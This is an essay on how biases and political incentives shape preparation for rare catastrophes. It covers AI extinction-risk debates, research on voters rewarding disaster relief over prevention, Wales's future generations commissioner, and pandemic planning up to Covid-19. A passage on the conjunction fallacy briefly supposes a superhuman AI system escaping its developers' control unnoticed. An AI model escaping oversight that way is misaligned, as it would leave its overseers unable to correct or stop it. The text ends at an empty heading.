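Roy-Stang and Davies extended Yudkowsky's list to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). Researchers have named more than 200 biases, many of which overlap, so Roy-Stang and Davies chose those that seemed most relevant and dropped those with weaker evidence or no convincing application. They described how each bias might affect views of AI, suggested remedies and often proposed a study. For example, researchers could test whether first impressions matter most by asking people how they first heard of advanced AI, how positive that account was, and what they think of the technology now.

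Their paper offers hypotheses about officials and developers, not measurements. As with floods and nuclear power, availability could bias estimates in either direction. Policymakers might underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers such an event, or overestimate it if they have just seen a film about killer robots.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch used a stricter test. In a 2018 draft that he later published as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, he chose biases that had reproduced well, because many famous psychology results had not. He settled on five:

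- the illusion of control, or overestimating one's influence over events
- scope insensitivity
- escalation of commitment, or persisting with a failing plan
- the mere-exposure effect, or growing fonder of things through familiarity
- optimism bias, or thinking oneself less at risk than others

Reviews of 53 experiments on the illusion of control and 208 on mere exposure supported Critch's choice of biases. Even reliable laboratory results may not apply to a cabinet meeting, though, and Critch was mainly concerned with the engineers who build AI. An engineer might come to trust a system too much after working with it every day, but a minister may never have used it.

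Critch removed the passage because a prospective co-author worried that AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. He also recalled that academics in 2018 were reluctant to acknowledge the risk of extinction because they feared looking weird. This differs from finding the risk absurd, since a person who privately takes it seriously may still keep quiet to protect their reputation, and officials have more reputation to lose than most.

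### Biases that could inflate the danger

The same psychology gives reasons to suspect the people who issue warnings. Strong feelings can make people neglect probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. Extinction is more frightening than a shock, and the earlier research on dread suggests that a new, uncontrollable technology would be especially alarming. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, describe an "AI X-risk heuristic" that draws attention to the worst imaginable outcome and away from how people actually use AI.

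Fiction may add to the effect. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries, and called this "generalization from fictional evidence". But fiction may also make people complacent. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), Posner thought that science fiction lulls people because its disasters often fail to happen, and Wiener thought that Hollywood made such disasters look silly. Determining the net effect would require empirical evidence, which these arguments don't provide.

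Detailed scenarios can also lead people into the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher figures, although the two events together could not be more likely than the break alone. A story about AI can mislead in the same way when each step sounds convincing. Suppose a catastrophe requires a company to build a superhuman system, lose control of it, fail to notice and then fail to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of about 6%.

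Yudkowsky replies that extinction does not depend on any one scenario. A vivid account of one route is less likely than it sounds, but there may be other routes, and their chances add to the total. Detailed reassurances are also less likely to be true than they sound. If safety depends on five independent safeguards all working, and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 59%. An official should therefore ask both sides which steps must all happen and which are alternatives.

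Self-selection is harder to correct. People who think AI will probably kill everyone are more likely to study the question, so a survey of specialists may partly reflect the beliefs that led them to join the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the most influential approach to existential risk rested on a moral outlook that most people do not share. They wanted the field to recruit more widely, use better methods of risk assessment and let the public help decide what to do. The gap between 86% and 23% in the British study supports their claim about values, but it does not show whether specialists also exaggerate the probability. Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who think AI is safe may be more willing to build it.

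The science writer Philip Ball suspects that the AI industry influences how AI risk is discussed. His article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) responds to warnings from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. Ball objects that journalists barely asked where such claims came from and assumed that the people building the technology must know best. He argues that AI companies have profited from a myth of brilliant men whose creations are dangerous because they are so powerful. He considers this framing a bigger problem than any particular estimate.

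A company may well benefit from making its product sound powerful, but talk of extinction also invites regulation. Financial interest is a poor explanation for why Coxon resigned, or why the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball's criticism is a good reason for officials to seek advice outside the industry, but they still have to judge the probability of extinction.

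### Why a diagnosis of bias does not settle the question

Yudkowsky ended his chapter by warning that explaining why someone doubts a claim does not show that the claim is true. He observed that any uncomfortable truth will seem to match some psychological error. He advised critics to find a factual mistake before turning to psychology, which hardly matters without one. Knowing about biases can also make people worse at reasoning. He cited experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge on gun control and affirmative action, in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased judgement because they could raise more objections to arguments they disliked.

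Yudkowsky also gave an example of his own overconfidence. He had once believed there was a 90% chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, he thought this forecast was "complete gibberish", because he had no basis for such precise numbers.

A diagnosis of bias can still help in deciding how much weight to give someone's opinion. Suppose an official dismisses 99% of false warnings about outlandish dangers and 80% of true ones. By Bayes' rule, that official's dismissal should lower a 1% estimate of the danger only to about 0.8%. If the official dismisses true and false warnings equally often, the dismissal should not change the estimate. The same applies to a campaigner who would raise the alarm whatever the evidence. In both cases, the estimate should rest on the other evidence. As Yudkowsky pointed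 out, anyone who wants to know the chance of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the record of past impacts.

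## From 2009: Evidence that voters reward relief more than prevention

A politician focused on the next election can see a worthwhile precaution as a bad bargain, as in the earlier $10 billion example. Suppose a city could build a barrier against a flood that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one flood is about 8% over a four-year term (1 − 0.98⁴) and about 45% over 30 years (1 − 0.98³⁰). The city would pay the whole cost before the next election, but most of the benefit would come after it.

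The politician may not get credit even for the protection that the barrier gives before the election. In 92% of terms no flood would have come anyway, and voters see only higher taxes and a calm river. If a flood does threaten, the barrier holds, and most voters never learn how bad the damage would have been. A politician who skips the barrier can spend the money on something visible and, if the city floods, can arrive with aid for the victims. The blame will also probably fall on someone else, because if the city floods within 30 years, there is an 83% chance that the first flood comes after the current term. Members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms, in which the chance of a flood is only about 4%.

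This reasoning assumes that voters reward relief more than prevention, which researchers can check against election results.

### Disaster spending and votes in US counties

The best-known test is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which covers about 3,100 US counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra compared the vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They counted spending after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, as relief, and spending beforehand, such as flood control, as preparedness. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide swings, so that a county's permanent party loyalties or a national recession would not distort the result.

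Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Within the margin of error, the same increase in preparedness spending could have gained the party at most about 0.1 points. Federal spending followed a similar pattern. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

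Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending. When this spending was 1% higher over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Nationally, that meant spending an extra $6.7 million to avoid $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one election cycle, so the researchers added later savings, discounting them at 4% a year and assuming that the defences lost 6% of their value each year. This brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

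People often quote the $15 figure without its margin of error, which runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average for projects that the government chose to fund. If officials picked the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less. Even $3 saved for every dollar spent would be a good return, so the conclusion that the government spent too little on preparedness does not depend on the exact number.

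Healy and Malhotra then tested several possible reasons why voters treated the two kinds of spending differently.

| Possible reason | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters remember only recent spending | Spending in the last year counts more | It counted about the same |
| Voters cannot tell which president paid | Projects finished within one term win votes | They won none |
| Voters notice only large projects | Large projects win votes | They won none |
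| Voters want money for themselves | Only direct payments win votes | True for relief |

Voters therefore remembered what a president had done two years earlier, but they rewarded disaster relief and not preparedness. The last row suggests that they may have been rewarding payments to individuals rather than relief in general, since relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no votes either. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that reached them directly.

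The design has other weaknesses. Counties where the president's party had done one percentage point better at the previous election received 1.8% more relief. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past votes, but if presidents also sent money to places where their support was already rising, the results would overstate how many votes relief won. Relief does not always win votes, either. The government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Most importantly, researchers cannot tell from election results what voters knew or wanted, so they cannot distinguish someone who had never heard of a flood-control project from someone who knew about it and did not care.

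### Why sensible voters might withhold credit

Voters may have good reasons for not rewarding prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which voters reason perfectly but cannot see politicians' motives. The voters in the model know that politicians spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect nearly all of these politicians and would punish any who spent more.

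As a simplified example, suppose voters believe that 80% of politicians are honest and 20% are corrupt and want to enrich their friends. An honest politician builds a flood barrier only when the danger is serious, which is 30% of the time. A corrupt one always builds, because friends get the contracts. Voters cannot judge the danger themselves. By Bayes' rule, a politician who builds has only a 55% chance of being honest, compared with 80% for an unknown challenger, so voters should choose the challenger. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs then stop building, even when the danger is serious. As a result, the city gets too little protection even though nobody has misjudged the odds.

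This account doesn't require voters or politicians to be biased. The model fits the county results, but those results could also arise if voters simply didn't notice the spending. Jonathan Woon tested a related model in the laboratory for *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice* (2014). The people playing voters could see which of two policies a politician had chosen but not whether it was the right one. They were more likely to re-elect politicians who chose the more popular policy, but they also favoured incumbents generally, which made the incentive to choose it weaker than the theory predicted. Most of the people playing politicians ignored that incentive. Real politicians have usually had to win elections to reach office, so they probably pay more attention to it.

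### Distrust and distant benefits

Even voters who believe in a project may doubt that they will see the benefits. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews used an experiment on Social Security, the US public pension system, to test how much delay matters. Participants read about a plan to raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. The researchers randomly varied whether those larger changes would begin in 5, 10 or 40 years.

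*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) describes the first wave, in which 1,067 Americans took part. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support was 10 points lower when the benefits were 40 years away than when they were five years away. Delay mattered most to people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money. In one version of the experiment, it lowered their willingness to pay by about 18 points but made no detectable difference to people who trusted the government more. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers tried several measures of trust and only this one showed the effect.

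Jacobs and Matthews (2012) concluded in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* that people discounted later benefits largely because they were uncertain about them. Participants doubted both that the policy would work and that future politicians would keep the promise. The researchers found little evidence of impatience, a preference for sooner benefits even when later ones are equally certain. The role of trust is disputed because at least one later experiment found that trust did not change how people reacted to delay.

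Doubt that a policy will last can justify heavily discounting its future benefits. If there is a 3% chance each year that the government will abandon a policy, the policy has an 86% chance of surviving for five years but only a 30% chance of surviving for 40. Even a perfectly patient voter should value a benefit due in 40 years about a third as much as the same benefit due in five. New Orleans residents had particular reason for such doubts. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the city's flood defences and planned to finish it by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Katrina struck.

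### Surveys that found support for prevention

Most Americans say they prefer prevention when asked directly. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. When asked whether the government should prioritise prevention or relief, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

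The 2021 survey also asked participants to imagine a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or more relief, and to compare that governor with one who had not. Extra spending on prevention increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

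People can claim to favour prevention without being willing to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums. Between 1990 and 2022, legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention on general election ballots, and voters approved nine (82%). They approved 75% of all the measures legislatures put on those ballots, but the difference means little with so few cases. One of the nine, a 2006 California measure, let the state borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. About 60% of likely voters with an opinion had supported it in a poll, and 64% of voters approved it.

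Healy and Malhotra had discussed the same measure but thought it passed because Katrina had made the danger vivid. They pointed out that interest in flood protection can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two questions were slightly different, but that alone would hardly explain such a large drop.

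The survey and election results can both be right, because a voter must hear about prevention before rewarding it. Participants in the imaginary election knew what the governor had done. In a real election, news reports of relief show flooded streets, while few people hear about a stronger levee. Suppose a project would persuade 2% of the voters who knew about it, but only one voter in 20 knew. The gain would be 0.1 percentage points, small enough to be consistent with the county results.

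Some evidence supports this explanation. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants for disaster preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. But FEMA did not choose the communities at random, so they may have differed in other ways.

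Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in 2022 that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee, so voters don't hear about it and the politician gets no credit, which makes the belief seem correct.

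Nicholas Short, one of the survey's three authors, goes further in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), telling officials that they are wrong if they assume voters won't reward prevention. The evidence does not justify that much confidence. The survey described prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which implied that the money would work, but voters who suspect waste doubt that it would. Participants did rate the risk of corruption as a fairly weak reason to prefer relief, which counts somewhat against Gailmard and Patty's explanation. But most of them were probably thinking of floods, storms and pandemics, and they might be less willing to pay for protection against something that has never happened.

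### Commissioners for future generations

If voters overlook prevention mainly because they don't know about it, politicians can publicise it. If the whole cost falls before the next election, governments can borrow, as California did, so that later taxpayers who benefit help to pay. If voters distrust the government's promises, it needs a way to make them harder to break. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews argued that people's support for public investment depends on whether the institutions in charge make the promised benefits believable.

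Wales has tried giving future generations an official representative. In 2015 its parliament, the Senedd, passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which requires public bodies to set objectives for meeting seven long-term goals. The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years, longer than any Senedd term. The commissioner advises public bodies and can formally review how well a body considers the long term. The body must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto its decisions or take it to court.

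The commissioner's influence on decisions is hard to measure. Sophie Howe, the first to hold the post, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it. He cited its cost and environmental effects, so he might have cancelled it without her opposition. In *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), the commissioner's office reported that 86% of surveyed stakeholders had a positive impression of its work. But approval from people who deal with the office does not show that it changes public bodies' decisions.

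In March 2026, the Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee published a more independent assessment, *Fit for the Future?*, which reviewed the Act's first ten years. The committee found that progress had been slow and uneven, and that few members of the public knew about the Act. Prevention was one of the areas that most needed improvement. In 2025, the Auditor General for Wales recommended ways to encourage preventive spending, including building it into the budget process, but the Welsh Government rejected the recommendation. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a committee member who had scrutinised the original bill, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise".

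The committee heard general agreement that the commissioner was good value for money, but admitted that this was difficult to assess. It considered the formal reviews effective, but accounting rules prevented the commissioner from carrying money over between years to pay for them. It asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. Even with that power, the office would deal mostly with ordinary long-term policy, such as health and transport, so its record offers little evidence about unprecedented catastrophes.

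Politicians can also get rid of such an office. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 but did not replace the first commissioner when that term ended in 2006. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008, then merged the post into the general ombudsman's office in 2012. The Welsh committee suggested that the Senedd, rather than the government, should appoint and fund future commissioners. That would give them some protection from ministers, but a majority in the Senedd could still abolish the post.

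## Before 2020: Pandemic plans, exercises and cuts

Pandemics occur only a few times a century, so officials who prepare for one usually leave office without learning whether the money was well spent. The decades before Covid-19 are still unusually well documented, because officials wrote plans, rehearsed them and recorded what went wrong. Some had also seen what happened to colleagues who acted on a warning that proved false.

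### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976 an influenza virus similar to the 1918 virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) explain why officials felt they had to decide within weeks. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Drug companies, which grew vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished that year's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would prevent them from resuming production for several months.

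A memo to the health secretary recommended vaccinating the whole country, arguing that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed, and the programme reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. No epidemic came, but doctors found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among those vaccinated. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. Officials halted the campaign in December, and a New York Times headline called it a "fiasco". The next health secretary dismissed the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency.

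That director was Sencer, so he had a personal reason to argue, as he and Millar do, that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. The cost-loss rule gives him some support. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported that the government's advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, though nobody had asked them for a number. If the chance was 2% and vaccination would have prevented 30,000 deaths in a pandemic, the programme would have saved 600 lives on average for its budget of $137 million, or about $230,000 per life. That is roughly $1.3 million in today's money, far less than the value US agencies now place on a life.

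But officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and given it to people only if the virus spread. One member of the CDC's advisory committee proposed this, and Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the government for treating production and vaccination as a single decision. Waiting would have prevented the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Sencer and Millar reply that influenza might have spread faster than officials could vaccinate people, but they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate.

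Sencer lost his job after acting on a danger that did not materialise. The lesson for other officials was that he would have kept it if he had done nothing. There was also a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination, according to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

In 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world, and governments ordered large amounts of vaccine. Most patients had a mild illness. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, similar to an ordinary flu season, although more of the victims were young. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million.

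Critics accused officials of overreacting. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained in 2010 of wasted money and unjustified fear. The medical journal *BMJ* reported that some experts who had advised the World Health Organization (WHO) on pandemics had also taken money from drug companies. Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 campaign, led an international review of WHO's response. In 2011 his committee reported finding no evidence of wrongdoing and warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

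France's stock of surgical masks fell from about a billion after the 2009 pandemic to roughly 117 million by early 2020. Embarrassment over the unused vaccine probably made ministers less willing to defend such spending. However, the government had also decided in 2013 that employers should buy masks for their own staff. That decision shifted the cost to employers and did not necessarily mean that the government denied the danger.

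Britain took more reassurance from the mild pandemic. An official review in 2010 called its response "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. The former judge Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that the mild pandemic had to some extent lulled the country's governments into a false sense of security. They came close to judging how bad a pandemic could be by the last one, much as Kates's householders did with floods.

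### American plans and warnings

The United States had begun its largest preparations four years before that pandemic. H5N1 bird flu was killing about half of the people known to have caught it in Asia, and President George W. Bush had spent part of the summer of 2005 reading a history of the 1918 pandemic. In November he announced a National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided about $6 billion, which paid for antiviral drugs, vaccine research and faster ways of making vaccine. The administration then gave federal departments a list of more than 300 tasks.

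Like the ozone treaty, Bush's strategy suggests that officials can act on a danger they have never experienced. Availability may still have helped, since the book gave him a vivid example and Hurricane Katrina had just shown him how politically damaging a poor response could be. The preparations then decayed. In 2009 the government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect health workers, from the national stockpile and never replaced most of them.

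In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, closed the White House office for global health security and merged its staff into a team that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. The office's head left the government. Beth Cameron, who had previously run the office, argued that its closure slowed the response to Covid-19, while Tim Morrison, who ran the merged team, said the work had continued. There is no way to test how the response would have gone if the office had stayed open. Earlier administrations had also dropped their health security posts and then restored them after a crisis. Bush's White House dropped its post in 2001 and restored it after that autumn's anthrax attacks, and Barack Obama's dropped the post before the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and restored it afterwards.

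Between January and August 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise involving 12 states, in which travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The draft report, dated October 2019, found that agencies were unsure who was in charge and lacked money for a response, and that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. The scenario was so close to what followed that a failure of imagination cannot explain the lack of preparation. Officials had only about three months to act on the report, but they had known about the shortage of respirators for years.

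The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by WHO and the World Bank after Ebola, issued *A World at Risk* in September 2019. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The board asked governments to commit money and set targets for September 2020, by which time Covid-19 had killed about a million people. Officials had only three months to act on this report, too little time to fairly blame them for not doing so. But according to *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024), governments had often failed to follow the detailed advice that panels gave them after SARS, the 2009 pandemic, MERS and Ebola.

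Officials also received reassurance from the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published in October 2019. It ranked the United States first and Britain second of 195 countries for preparedness. Both then had some of the higher death rates among rich countries. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that the index had been a very poor guide to what happened. A 2023 study did find that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths once researchers allowed for age and under-reporting. Even with that average relationship, a British minister could not safely take second place to mean that the country was ready.

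### Exercise Cygnus and the unfinished work

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, local agencies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus infected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The report on the exercise found that Britain's plans and capacity were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It set out 22 detailed lessons on matters such as hospital capacity, social care and the management of deaths.

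Prime Minister Theresa May and other ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 and agreed to set up a board to improve readiness. According to Hallett's first report, their committee never met again. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. It completed a draft emergency law and some of the planning for excess deaths. In June 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

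The pandemic work was already short of people in August 2017, and Hallett concluded that it would have missed its deadline even without Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Several witnesses blamed Yellowhammer for the delay. This is a reasonable rival explanation, because a no-deal exit had a date and a substantial chance of happening, so it made sense to move staff from preparing for a pandemic that might be decades away. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had even made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because it brought in about 15,000 staff and improved knowledge of supply chains.

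Competing priorities are a weaker excuse for neglecting cheap tasks. In February 2016 officials had held a smaller exercise, Alice, on an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. They asked for 12 actions, including a briefing paper on how South Korea had contained MERS the year before and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone and never completed either of these two. The briefing paper would have cost almost nothing, so the cost-loss rule cannot justify leaving it unwritten. But an organisation can forget such a task without anyone deciding that the danger was unreal.

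Exercises did sometimes change officials' minds. During Cygnus, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country so that doctors could save more lives overall. He refused, and officials wrote new procedures for making such decisions. An exercise can apparently give officials some experience of events that have not happened before, but only of the situations it includes. No British exercise before 2020, including Cygnus, rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

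### Influenza and groupthink

Hallett found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planning mainly for influenza was easy to defend at the time, because influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. By 2019, SARS had killed fewer than 800 people worldwide and MERS fewer than 900.

Officials could have recognised without hindsight that planning for almost nothing but influenza was a mistake. In 2018 WHO's list of diseases in urgent need of research included SARS, MERS and "Disease X", an infection not yet discovered. Britain had a programme for dangerous new infections, but Public Health England, the agency responsible, planned for a few hundred cases at most. Britain's influenza strategy, unchanged since 2011, concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and included little on stopping the spread, so it gave the government no reason to build a large testing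 system. Yet the Health Protection Agency had concluded in 2005 that tracing and quarantine worked against SARS even without a vaccine.

Other countries' preparations had the same gap. Rietveld and colleagues found that most national exercises dealt with influenza, and that some plans advised against masks and border closures. A 2019 Dutch exercise simulated an influenza epidemic but dealt mainly with communication and coordination between managers. Participants later said it was nothing like the real pandemic.

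Many of the inquiry's witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. They included the former prime minister David Cameron, Hunt and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. Two witnesses, the public health official Jenny Harries and the historian Claas Kirchhelle, rejected the idea. Hallett thought groupthink was at least partly responsible for the mistaken beliefs that Britain was well prepared, that planning for influenza would be enough, and that nobody needed to examine measures such as lockdowns in advance.

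Blaming groupthink suits the people who ran the system because it spreads the blame. Hallett observed that the word describes an outcome without explaining it. Her evidence also supports a more mundane explanation, that advisers kept to the questions they were given. Even a committee of independent thinkers would have said nothing about coronaviruses if nobody had asked. The virologist Wendy Barclay, who sat on the government's advisory group for new respiratory viruses, said that officials and ministers had filled its agendas, leaving no time to consider the unexpected. Peter Horby, who later chaired the group, said the health department had neither expected nor encouraged it to go beyond the questions it received.

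Hallett recommended that governments regularly use "red teams", groups of outsiders, both specialists and non-specialists, who challenge official plans and advice. Britain's defence ministry had already published guidance on red teams in 2010, a government review recommended them for unlikely disasters in 2011, and outside "challenge groups" helped with the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. Those groups often had narrow instructions, so their failure to prevent the mistakes of 2020 is weak evidence of what a team with a broader remit could do. There is also little evidence that red teams work. Joyce, Risely and colleagues (2023), in *What Can Public Health Administration Learn from the Decision-Making Processes during COVID-19?*, knew of no study that had tested organisation-wide procedures for reducing bias in public health administration.

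### The lost month

The inquiry's second report, *Module 2 Report*, appeared in November 2025 and covered decisions taken during the pandemic. In it, Hallett summed up the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". Officials knew that the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case, and that it was causing more serious illness in China than the official figures showed. The governments still did not speed up their preparations, partly because of what Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* calls "misleading assurances" from the health department.

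Joyce and colleagues suggest that people misjudged how quickly an epidemic grows. If new infections rise from 500 to 1,000 a day in three days, someone who expects the same increase of 500 every three days will predict about 2,200 a day a week later. If infections keep doubling every three days, the true figure will be about 5,000. This error is a bias by the strictest standard because the correct number can be calculated from the growth rate.

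British scientific advisers understood exponential growth, however, and some had other, possibly mistaken, reasons for delay. They worried that people would tire of restrictions, and that suppressing the virus in spring would bring a worse wave in winter, when hospitals are busiest. The influenza strategy also included no tested way to stop an epidemic.

Hallett reported that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. This figure comes from a model, and its accuracy depends on how much people had already changed their behaviour. The statistician Simon Wood argues that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began on March 23, in which case an earlier one would have saved fewer lives than the model estimates. Preparing in February is easier to defend than locking down then, since officials could have bought equipment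 and expanded testing at modest cost while they waited for better evidence.

### Places with experience of SARS

If people learn about danger mainly from experience, places that suffered from SARS in 2003 should have reacted faster to Covid-19, and many did. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, the day China reported the outbreak to WHO. Lechanoine and Gangi (2020), in *COVID-19*, attribute the early action in Taiwan and South Korea to memories of SARS. They are probably right about Taiwan, but South Korea had only three SARS cases. It was shaped more by the 2015 MERS outbreak, in which 186 people fell ill and the government quarantined about 17,000.

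The table compares probable SARS cases with the Covid-19 deaths that each place had reported by the end of 2020.

| Place | SARS cases, 2002 to 2003 | Covid-19 deaths per million, 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 0.3 |
| Canada | 251 | 410 |
| Singapore | 238 | 5 |
| Vietnam | 63 | 0.4 |
| United States | 27 | 1,050 |
| Australia | 6 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 1,100 |
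| South Korea | 3 | 18 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 5 |
| Japan | 0 | 27 |

Some countries' actions did not match their experience of SARS. New Zealand and Australia had almost no experience of it, yet they closed their borders in March 2020 and kept deaths low, though deaths are only a rough guide to how soon officials acted. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and a public inquiry urged the country not to wait for scientific certainty next time. Yet in 2019 Canada closed a warehouse and threw away about 2 million expired respirators without replacing them. China had the most SARS cases, but in the first weeks of the 2019 outbreak local authorities in Wuhan reprimanded doctors who warned colleagues about the new disease. Those authorities had reason to fear their superiors, and remembering SARS did not change that.

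Geography also helped. Taiwan, New Zealand and Australia are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so all four could control arrivals more easily than most of Europe could. Taiwan distrusted information from Beijing for political reasons. Its vice-president, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during SARS.

Past epidemics left some countries with new institutions and laws as well as memories. After SARS, Taiwan created a permanent command centre for epidemics. After MERS, South Korea changed its laws to let laboratories use new tests in an emergency, and built up a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Officials would still have had these tools in January 2020 even if they had never thought about SARS or MERS.

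SARS and MERS gave everyone useful evidence that strict measures could stop a coronavirus, so learning from those outbreaks was not in itself a bias. British officials could have learned the same lesson from a briefing paper on South Korea, but they did not have one. Britain's health department had started a project on East Asian quarantine methods, then suspended it in 2016 while cutting back its workload. The failure to learn from South Korea fits the idea that people give too much weight to their own experience and too little to other people's, but it is equally consistent with an overworked department.

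### Panic and neglect

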